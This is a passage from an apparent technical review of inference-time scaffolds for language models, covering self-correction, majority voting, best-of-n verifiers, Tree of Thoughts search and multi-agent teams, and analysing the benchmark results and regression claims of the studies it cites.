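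Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt can make revision look useful. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that all of them were required. When Huang and colleagues stated this requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

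Later findings are less negative. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that revision improves results on average, whether models rely on their own judgement or use outside resources, and that the gains are steadier with outside resources.

### The repair-and-spoil formula

Suppose a model's drafts are right on a share p of the tasks. Revision repairs a share a of the wrong drafts and spoils a share b of the right ones. After one round, the right answers consist of the right drafts that survived, p(1 − b), and the wrong drafts that the model repaired, (1 − p)a. Subtracting the original accuracy gives the gain:

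p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a − p = (1 − p)a − pb.

The gain is zero when a = p(a + b), so the break-even accuracy is

p* = a / (a + b).

Revision helps below p* and hurts above it. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for accuracy after revision, and *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) applies the same formula to agents that persuade one another.

If self-correction repairs 20% of a model's wrong answers (a = 0.20) and spoils 5% of its right ones (b = 0.05), it breaks even at an initial accuracy of 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. A model that starts at 50% gains 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.05, or 7.5 points. A model that starts at 90% gains 2 points from repairs but loses 4.5 from spoiled answers, so it ends 2.5 points worse off. If a and b stay fixed, the gain falls linearly as initial accuracy rises, because there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right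 ones to spoil.

But the rates may not stay fixed. Suppose the stronger model still repairs 20% of its errors but spoils only 1% of its right answers. Its break-even accuracy rises to about 0.95, and at 90% accuracy it gains 1.1 points. The trend across models therefore depends on how the repair rate a and the spoil rate b change with capability. As accuracy rises, b must be smaller relative to a for revision to help. At 90% accuracy, it must be less than a ninth of a.

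The formula also explains why using an answer key inflated the early results. If the loop stops whenever the draft is right, b is zero and revision can't lower accuracy, even if the model judges its drafts poorly.

Yang and colleagues measured both rates for 11 models by asking each question a second time. The table shows five of them on GSM8K, with the break-even points calculated from their rates:

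| Model | Accuracy before | Repair rate a | Spoil rate b | Break-even | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% | +7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 88% | +2.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.7% | 48.1% | 2.7% | 95% | +2.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 99% | +0.2 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had the same break-even accuracy, but GPT-3.5 Turbo started below it and GPT-4 Turbo above it. Llama3-70B was nearly as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo but still gained, because it corrected twice as large a share of its errors as GPT-4 Turbo did.

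The wording of the prompt also affects these rates. When Yang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for faults, its repair rate rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but its spoil rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. By the formula, these changes turn a gain of 7.1 points into a loss of about 2. Published self-correction results for the same model could therefore differ because researchers worded the revision prompt differently.

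### How the rates change with capability

The most useful recent measurements come from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, who tested five models without any outside feedback. They report how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, as shares of all questions. Dividing these by the shares of wrong and right drafts gives a and b. These are the results on the open-ended questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard:

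| Model | Accuracy before | Repair rate a | Spoil rate b | Break-even | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17.0% | 15% | 24% | 39% | +8.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | 37% | +3.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 76% | +11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.2% | 24% | 25% | 49% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% | +1.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro corrected the smallest share of its errors, but it hardly ever changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If it had done so at Claude Haiku 4.5's rate, it would have lost about 17 points. The gains of the four weaker models follow no clear order.

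The pattern is clearer on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Checking such values is much easier than finding them, so a model has a good chance of noticing its own mistakes. The five models' first-draft accuracy ranged from 34.6% to 97.0%. From least to most accurate, they corrected 50%, 57%, 73%, 68% and 100% of their errors. Mistral Large changed 6% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the others changed less than 1%. The stronger models were generally better at revising, but the gains from revision fell steadily from 30.3 points to 3.0 because they had fewer errors to correct.

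Revision can also raise the score of a model that revises badly. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 2.5 points. It had answered only 11% correctly at first, so it had few right answers to lose, and its second attempt was probably just another guess. The scores of the four weaker models on this test differ by multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions, so a gain of 2.5 points is only about five questions.

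Stav and colleagues' comparison has other limits. Each model had one prompt per benchmark, the baseline was the first draft alone, and the "Gemini Pro" results come from Gemini 3 Pro on some benchmarks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on others.

Researchers disagree about whether stronger models repair a larger share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that the strongest of three models repaired the smallest share on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat, with 94% accuracy, repaired 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to fix than arithmetic slips.

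The evidence for this is limited. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and repaired five, so the 95% interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35% and overlaps the intervals for the other two models. The models also classified their own errors. Li asked the models to revise only their wrong answers, so the study doesn't measure b. If DeepSeek-Chat changed more than five of its 470 right answers to wrong ones, revision would lower its accuracy.

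*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports a different result for inserted errors. When researchers planted mistakes in models' reasoning and let the models continue, success rates fell by an average of 78 points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 42 for larger ones, excluding DeepSeek-R1. The two findings could both be true if larger models are better at recovering from a given error but have the most trouble detecting errors they make on their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that most models fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct in text from elsewhere, and that this blind spot is about as large in big models as in small ones.

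### Reflection that models have already learned

Many recent models review their answers without a scaffold. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined eight reasoning models, from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of math problems. The researchers used a language model to find where each chain of thought first reached an answer, and counted everything after that as reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

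They then trained two small models on chains of thought cut off at different points, from just after the first answer to just after the sixth. Models trained on the longest chains scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Of this difference, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from corrections. This supports the idea that training can absorb a scaffold's benefit, though in an unexpected way. Training on many reflections seems to improve the first answer, which leaves less for later revision to fix. The experiment covers only mathematics and models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

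### A reasoning loop on three small models

In the Reasoning Loop from *AstroMind*, the model lists the conditions of the problem, chooses formulas, and checks the units at each step. It then checks whether the result is physically plausible and, if it isn't, returns to earlier assumptions. The earlier suggestion that the loop helps more when a model is already more capable is based on three models with 8 billion parameters each.

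Their accuracy figures don't clearly support this. When judging how threatening a spacecraft's behaviour was, Llama-3, the weakest model, rose from 18.5% to 28.3%, while Qwen3 fell from 45.5% to 44.7%. Both gained less than 2 points at inferring a spacecraft's intentions, and Llama-3's gain amounted to one question out of 66. Support for the suggestion comes mainly from numerical estimates, where the loop cut Qwen3's median error from 5.0% to 1.6% but left Llama-3's at about 99%.

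DeepSeek-R1 seemed to improve greatly with the loop, but the loop condition also doubled the context window from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. Without the loop, the model's long reasoning often filled the window before it could answer, and it answered only 99 of 399 questions, compared with 248 with the loop. The scores therefore cover different sets of questions, and the larger window alone might explain much of the improvement.

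### Revising alone or in a group

A model can also revise its answer after reading other answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared this kind of debate with isolated self-correction. Ten copies of a model answered each question and revised twice. In the debate, each copy read the other nine answers before revising, while in self-correction it saw only its own. Both conditions ended with a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects.

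| Model and benchmark | One answer | Self-correction and vote | Debate and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 53.7% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 46.0% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

Self-correction scored higher than debate in every row, although both of Llama's differences could be due to chance, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Debate's worst result, Ministral on GSM-Hard, fits the formula. In the final round, the agents corrected 10.7% of their wrong answers but abandoned 70.0% of their right ones, so the break-even accuracy was only 13%.

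The large gains from self-correction partly reflect a weak baseline. The first prompt for GSM-Hard asked for at most four lines of working, and revision let the models calculate further. When a single Qwen agent was allowed to write more and told to check its work, it scored 43.5% instead of 25.6%. On MMLU, the same change raised its score to 66.7%, matching ten agents revising alone while using a tenth of the tokens.

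Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM-Hard. Its spoil rate in self-correction was 1.7%, against 6.2% for the smaller model. Self-correction raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 63.0%, a gain of 11.5 points over a single answer, compared with 35.4 points for the smaller model. The larger model finished only 2 points ahead. Every test in the study used 100 questions per benchmark, except the test of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, which used 1,017.

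With built-in reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on GSM-Hard with one answer, 73.0% with a vote over ten first drafts, and 73.6% with two rounds of self-correction before the vote. On MMLU, these methods scored 85%, 86% and 87%, while debate scored 90%.

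## Voting over samples and tree search

Reflection scaffolds work on one draft at a time. Other scaffolds have the model attempt the same question several times and choose among the attempts by vote or with a scorer. They can wait until the attempts are complete or discard weak ones partway through.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, the vote over sampled chains of thought described earlier, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The vote counts only the final answers. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to that chain. On GSM8K, the largest PaLM model scored 74.1% with weighted votes and 74.4% with a plain count.

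A plain vote count works only if a program can check whether two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for essays or proofs.

The researchers took 40 samples per question and compared the vote with a single greedy chain of thought. These are the results on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic word problems:

| Model | GSM8K, one chain | Gain from voting | MultiArith, one chain | Gain from voting |
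|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | +3.2 | 10.7% | +4.3 |
| GPT-3 code-davinci-001 | 14.6% | +8.8 | 59.5% | +23.2 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | +10.6 | 51.8% | +23.9 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | +17.9 | 94.7% | +4.6 |
| GPT-3 code-davinci-002 | 60.1% | +17.9 | 96.2% | +3.8 |

Wang, Wei and colleagues stressed that the gain grows with model size, which is broadly true on GSM8K. On MultiArith, the gain rises and then falls because the two strongest models had almost no errors left to fix. The trend therefore depends on how hard the questions are, even with the same models and scaffold.

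### Why the gain rises and then falls

Suppose that each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. A majority of five is right if at least three samples are right, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The second column of this table gives the result for several values of p. The other two columns change the assumptions.

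| One sample (p) | Majority of five, only one wrong answer possible | Vote of five, wrong answers all different | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.544 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.844 | 0.969 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.975 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With only one possible wrong answer, voting lowers a weak model's accuracy by 13.7 points at p = 0.3 and has no effect at p = 0.5. The gain peaks at 14.7 points when p is about 0.76, then falls to 9.1 points at p = 0.9 and 2 points at p = 0.98.

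Most questions have many wrong answers, though. If no two wrong samples ever agree, two right ones are enough to win the vote, and a single right one wins a fifth of the time if the program breaks ties at random. Voting then helps even at p = 0.3, and the gain peaks at about 34 points near p = 0.5. This explains how LaMDA could gain 10.6 points on GSM8K when it was right only 17.1% of the time. Real tasks fall between these two columns, since some wrong answers are more common than others.

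### Samples that repeat the same mistake

The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every question. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives each question its own p. As votes are added, the probability that the model gets a two-answer question right approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below. In the paper's experiments, taking more samples lowered accuracy on questions selected because the right answer was not the most common one.

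Average accuracy therefore doesn't determine the gain from voting. Consider three models that all average 70% on two-answer questions. The first has p = 0.7 on every question, and a vote of five raises its accuracy to 83.7%. The second has p = 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the rest, and the same vote raises its accuracy to only 74.6%. The third is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the others, so its accuracy stays at 70% because its errors are perfectly correlated and extra samples add no information.

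This affects whether the gains persist because training may remove careless slips sooner than misunderstandings. That would follow if, as Li suggests, strong models make fewer but deeper errors. The gain from voting would then shrink faster than the remaining room for improvement.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested how much identical voters add, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families), seven benchmarks and up to 16 voters. Adding more identical voters helped little after about four. Sixteen of them averaged 65.3%, while two voters with different models and different personas (such as "expert mathematician" and "careful logician") reached 67.7%. The best result for varied voters was 76.9%.

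The comparison somewhat favors the mixed group because the score for identical voters is an average over the three models. A mixed group could beat that average just by containing the best of the three. The experiment doesn't show how the mixed group compares with 16 copies of the best model.

Yang, Qu and colleagues explain the plateau by counting *effective channels*, or independent sources of evidence about the answer. If each channel uncovers a missing piece of evidence with probability α, then K channels leave at most a share (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty. With α = 0.3, one channel leaves at most 70% and four leave at most 24%. Sixteen voters that reason alike may count as little more than one channel.

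K is not directly observable, so the estimate comes from converting the voters' outputs into vectors and measuring how many different directions these span. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the estimate was 1.20 for identical voters and 1.52 for voters that differed in both model and persona, and accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%. But the estimate can mislead, because voters can word their answers differently and still make the same mistakes. Personas alone raised the estimate to 1.35 and accuracy by only 0.2 points, while mixing models raised the estimate to 1.25 and accuracy by 2.5 points.

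*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) found small gains for stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one chain of thought and 99.6% with 15, which removed four fifths of its remaining errors but used about 15 times the tokens. On HotpotQA, 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250. These benchmarks were nearly too easy for the models, so small gains were almost inevitable. The results show little about how much voting would help the same models on questions they get right half the time.

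Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell slightly beyond 15 samples. Loo attributes this to extra wrong chains in the pool. The test is weak because a second model call, rather than a program counting votes, picked the most consistent answer, and a slight fall on 250 questions could be due to chance.

### Best-of-n with a verifier

*Best-of-n* replaces the vote with a score. The program samples n complete answers, a *verifier* scores each one, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer. The verifier can be a separate model, the base model itself, or an ordinary program such as a set of unit tests.

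The last column of the table above gives the limit of this approach, 1 − (1 − p)^5 for five samples, because a perfect verifier needs only one right answer among them. Its gain peaks at about 53 points when p is near one third. Better selection therefore moves the peak towards weaker models, so a study that finds the gain from best-of-n shrinking as models improve might find the gain from a simple vote over the same samples growing.

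Real verifiers are far from this limit. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 23 sets of math problems. At least one answer was right 79.8% of the time. A majority vote scored 71.4% and a trained verifier scored 72.7%, so the verifier gained only 1.3 of the 8.4 points between the vote and perfect selection.

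### Tree of Thoughts

Voting and best-of-n both let every attempt run to the end, even if it went wrong in the first line. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, proposed scoring partial solutions so that the program can drop bad ones early. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 the scaffold works like this:

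1. **Propose.** The model lists possible next steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. **Score.** The model judges whether the numbers left over can still make 24 and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times for each candidate.
3. **Expand.** The program keeps the five best candidates and asks the model for next steps from each. One of these might be 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24.

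This version is a breadth-first search, which advances several candidates together. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first search, which follows the most promising candidate until the model judges some remaining clue impossible to fill. The program then *backtracks*, returning to the previous state to try the next option. It got 60% of words right, compared with 20% without backtracking. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) reviews later systems and finds a similar division, with best-first search for shallow tasks with definite rules and methods that look further ahead for long chains of reasoning.

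On 100 hard Game of 24 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain-of-thought, 9% with a vote over 100 chains and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. Counting a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 chains was right raised the chain-of-thought score only to 49%. About 60% of the chains had failed after their first step. Tree of Thoughts generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, slightly fewer than the 100 chains, but cost more ($0.74 against $0.47).

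The gain depended on the model and the task. On the Game of 24, GPT-3.5 rose only from 3% to 19%, a far smaller gain than GPT-4's. On a creative writing task that GPT-4 graded out of 10, GPT-3.5 gained more, rising by 1.46 points compared with 0.63 for GPT-4. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 already scored 86% with chain-of-thought and rose to 90%.

### Proposing and scoring

A tree search must both generate good steps and identify them, and different models can do each task. Wang, Jain and colleagues separated these roles on the same 100 puzzles. "First choice" counts a puzzle as solved only if the search's top-ranked answer was right, and "any candidate" counts it as solved if any final answer was right.

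| Proposer | Scorer | First choice | Any candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 30% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | random choice | 0% | 4% |

Yao and colleagues had found much the same with the mixed pairs, which reached 64% when GPT-4 proposed and 31% when GPT-4 scored. A better proposer added over 40 points, while a better scorer added about 5. But the search collapsed with a random scorer, so the search needs a competent scorer even if an excellent one adds little. The weaker scorer also cut the cost of the 100 puzzles from $159.87 to $33.53.

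The Game of 24 is unusually easy to score, because it is fairly clear whether two or three small numbers can make 24. On other tasks the scorer is often the weak part. When Wang, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge answers to GSM8K problems, it was right 93.7% of the time, but most of the answers were correct, and it rejected only 16% of the wrong ones. On MATH it rejected 46% of the wrong answers and also 9% of the right ones.

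*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) found that tree search needs a scorer with at least 90% accuracy to improve much on ranking finished answers. This threshold should be interpreted with care, because GPT-4 would pass it based on the GSM8K result while missing most errors.

Partial solutions are also harder to score than finished ones. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) calls models that score finished answers *outcome reward models* and models that score partial solutions *process reward models*. Cinquin and colleagues tested several tree searches with a process reward model. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with whether the final answer was correct near the end of a solution, and at about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The best search generated considerably more tokens than best-of-8 but did no better, reaching 71.9% compared with 72.7%. Greedy best-first search, which always continues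 from the highest-scoring partial solution, relied most directly on the early scores and reached only 46%.

A stronger base model may therefore make a search more effective, since it proposes better steps and probably judges them better. But it also makes fewer of the early mistakes that a search can catch, which may reduce the gain from searching.

### Equal budgets

Wang, Jain and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of queries and tokens for several scaffolds. They gave each scaffold about 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question and tested them on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The models, now several generations old, ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to GPT-4.

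Self-consistency usually beat both multi-agent debate and Reflexion at the same budget, except on HotpotQA, where all three did about equally well. Self-consistency improved smoothly with more samples, while debate improved little after its first round because the agents' answers became more alike. Reflexion did worst unless the program used the answer key to determine when to stop. The pattern was similar for weak and strong models, so these results give no sign that better models made debate or reflection worth the extra tokens.

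Tree of Thoughts, by contrast, found that search helped the stronger model more, but it tested search only on the Game of 24, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When any correct candidate counts, search raised the share of puzzles GPT-4 solved from 56% with 100 chains of thought to 76%, but lowered GPT-3.5's share from 46% to 35%. Counting any correct candidate is reasonable here because a few lines of code can check whether an equation equals 24. If only the first choice counts, GPT-3.5 also gained from search, from 4% to 25%, but much less than GPT-4, which rose from 17% to 74%.

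### Can training absorb a search?

If a model can learn to try an approach, abandon it and try another within its own reasoning, external search should add less. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* tests this by training a student model on records of a base model running inside a search program.

The first experiments used tiny models with about 0.68 million parameters. In one program, the model proposes a move and a verifier estimates the model's chance of finishing correctly from there. The more the move lowers that chance, the more likely the program is to undo it. Another program runs *A\* search*, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimated total number of moves, and considers only the two next moves the model rates most likely. On Sokoban, the A\* program solved about 99% of puzzles. A student model of the same size as the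 base model stayed near the base model's accuracy, even with more training, twenty times more search records or a different mix of puzzles.

Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest ones outperformed the small model with its backtracking program, but when the program was A\*, they only narrowed the gap from 65 points to 13. Simpler programs were also easier to learn. When the program just deleted the last four tokens after an error and let the model try again, a student of the same size nearly matched it on familiar bracket sequences. However, the student had little to learn, because the base model already got 94.7% of those sequences right.

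#### Where absorption is impossible

The proof concerns a different task, deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one point to another. The base model only determines whether an edge runs from point u to point v. The program keeps a list of the points it has reached, queries the model about edges leading out of them and adds new points until it reaches the target or has no points left to check. For N points this takes at most N² queries.

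The student must decide from the whole graph, with a fixed number of layers and a short chain of thought. The argument that it can't do so on every graph is based on circuits of fixed depth. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a circuit can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers. This still holds with a short chain of thought, because there are few enough possible chains for the circuit to check them all in parallel. But path-finding is among the hardest problems in the class NL, and most researchers believe such circuits can't solve every problem in that class.

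The proof covers only short chains of thought, whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A graph with 1,000 points takes a million bits to write down, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. Even with a constant factor of 10, the student could write only 200 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models use on a hard problem. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that a model with a long chain of thought could do the search itself.

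#### Where a longer chain catches up

An experiment on modular arithmetic supports this. The researchers trained small models to simplify expressions with 20 operators, keeping only remainders after division by 11. The models wrote the first L steps of the solution before answering. The search program sampled 16 candidates for each step, and an oracle that knew the correct solution picked a valid one.

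With the program, accuracy was high for every L. Without it, accuracy was low for short chains, rose sharply between 18 and 19 steps, and matched the program at 19 and 20. The paper's introduction also reports that a model with a long enough chain outperforms one that combines a shorter chain with search. But the task favours the chain, since it has one known sequence of steps and the model only has to write nearly all of it.

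#### Larger models and built-in reasoning

The next test used competition math and Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off. A program called Branching samples several solutions and has the model combine them in groups until one remains. The base model solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% with Branching, which used 85 calls. A student model of the same size, trained to write out the whole process in one go, levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter student beat the 1.7-billion-parameter model running Branching, but the larger model might score higher still if it ran Branching too.

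They also tried Branching on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model for olympiad proofs built from a reasoning model. On 300 problems, trees of five to seven calls did not clearly beat a single call, but a tree of 40 calls did. These trees combine complete proofs rather than search over partial ones, so they are only indirect evidence about Tree of Thoughts. The researchers also chose problems of medium difficulty, where a scaffold has the most room to help. QED-Nano's developers reported a larger gain from a similar program on another set of proof problems, from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens. Built-in reasoning had not made the external program redundant for this small model.

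## Debate and teams of agents

Voting keeps a model's attempts separate, whereas debates and teams add messages between them. Each member of a team, or *agent*, is a model with its own instructions and its own *context*, the text it can read. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested a simple team of debating copies, which mostly did worse than copies that revised alone. But their questions fitted easily into one prompt. The case for teams is stronger on tasks that take many actions, where search results and tool output fill up a single agent's context.

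### What passes between the agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four common ways of organizing a team of agents. The last column shows how many more turns each team took than the single agent, which averaged 7.2 turns.

| Arrangement | What the agents exchange | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing. Three agents work alone, and the system joins their reports without comparing them. | 58% |
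| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds and settle on a common answer. | 263% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator gives subtasks to three workers and checks what they send back, for up to five rounds. | 285% |
| Hybrid | The same as centralised, but the workers can also message one another. | 515% |

A single agent has its whole history in one context, while team members have to compress their findings into messages, which can lose details. Kim and colleagues also gave teams and single agents about the same number of reasoning tokens, so a team that spends more turns on coordination has fewer left for the task.

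Two of their examples show when this is worthwhile. In PlanCraft, a planning test based on Minecraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. In Finance Agent, a test of financial research, one worker can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. None needs the others' results until the orchestrator combines the reports.

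Checking can also catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use information already established. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline and 8.3% for the centralised team. The hybrid team introduced a new kind of error, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4%.

Some teams don't need to be teams at all. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, argues that one agent can do a team's work if the members can take turns, can all read the full history and all use the same model. A loop between a writer and a critic meets these conditions. Debate, parallel sampling and teams whose members hold private information don't. Li folded three such teams into single calls to GPT-4o-mini, which worked through each role in turn. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on GSM8K and rose from 84%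 to 88% on HotpotQA, and the single calls used 54% fewer tokens on average. (The third test, on HumanEval, checked only whether the code was valid Python, and both versions scored 100%.)

### What 260 configurations showed

Kim and colleagues tested the five arrangements with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations instead of 270. The strongest models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all nine are now more than a year old.

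The results are averages over models, in percent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (centralised) |
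| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| PlanCraft (planning) | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

The paper's headline figures are relative changes. The +80.8% is a gain of 28.2 points for the centralised team on Finance Agent, and the −70.0% is a loss of 39.8 points for the independent team on PlanCraft. Across all benchmarks and arrangements, the average relative change was −0.3%.

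The task therefore mattered much more than having a team. Kim and colleagues also found that teams help where a single agent is weak and hurt where it is already strong. The change came at about 45% single-agent accuracy. This pattern, which they call *capability saturation*, bears directly on whether gains persist as base models improve.

### Where the 45% comes from

The threshold comes from a regression that predicts each configuration's score from 19 terms, including the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single agent's accuracy on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues first standardised these quantities, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

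Let N be the standardised number of agents (on a log scale) and B the standardised single-agent accuracy. The threshold uses two terms:

0.040 N − 0.236 N B = N (0.040 − 0.236 B).

The second term is an *interaction*, so the effect of adding agents can depend on how well a single agent already performs. Adding agents stops helping when the bracket reaches zero, at B = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert that value of B back to a raw accuracy of about 45%.

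The threshold lies 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent accuracy, and the six single-agent scores in the table above average 45.5%. The threshold is probably near the middle of the data because teams broke even on average, so a line for their gain that falls as single-agent accuracy rises will tend to cross zero there. More benchmarks like Finance Agent would probably have raised the threshold, and more like PlanCraft would have lowered it.

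The threshold's location is also imprecise, because the 95% interval for the coefficient of 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. If the standard deviation of single-agent accuracy were 20 points, that interval alone would allow a threshold from about 39% to 58%. The calculation also leaves out other terms that change when a team replaces a single agent, such as overhead and efficiency.

A further problem is that the 260 scores are not independent. Some predictors, such as the number of tools, are the same for every configuration on a benchmark, so for those the study really has six observations. *Cluster-robust* standard errors allow for this by treating the scores within each benchmark as related. With this correction, only two of the six key terms that Kim and colleagues list remained significant at the 5% level:

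| Term | p-value before | p-value after |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent accuracy | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Error amplification × single-agent accuracy | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| General capability | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Number of agents × single-agent accuracy | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Number of tools | <0.001 | 0.172 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 |

The fourth row, the interaction behind the threshold, did not hold up. Kim and colleagues still call capability saturation their most robust finding because the first row did. But that row's coefficient is positive (0.250), which means that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher. This would be true even if teams helped everywhere. The second row is better evidence for saturation because it implies that error-spreading arrangements do worse where the single agent is strong.

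The regression also predicts scores only modestly well. It explained 37.3% of the variation in scores across held-out configurations, compared with 36.0% for a version that used only general capability, number of tools and number of agents. It did better at choosing between arrangements, picking the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But for each of three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best at web research.

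### What the check on 16 cases can show

Kim and colleagues also checked the threshold on eight models and two benchmarks. In 15 of the 16 cases, the best of the four teams beat the single agent if the single agent scored below 45% and lost to it otherwise. These are the scores, in percent:

| Model | SWE-bench: single | Centralised | Best of four | Terminal-Bench: single | Centralised | Best of four |
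|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
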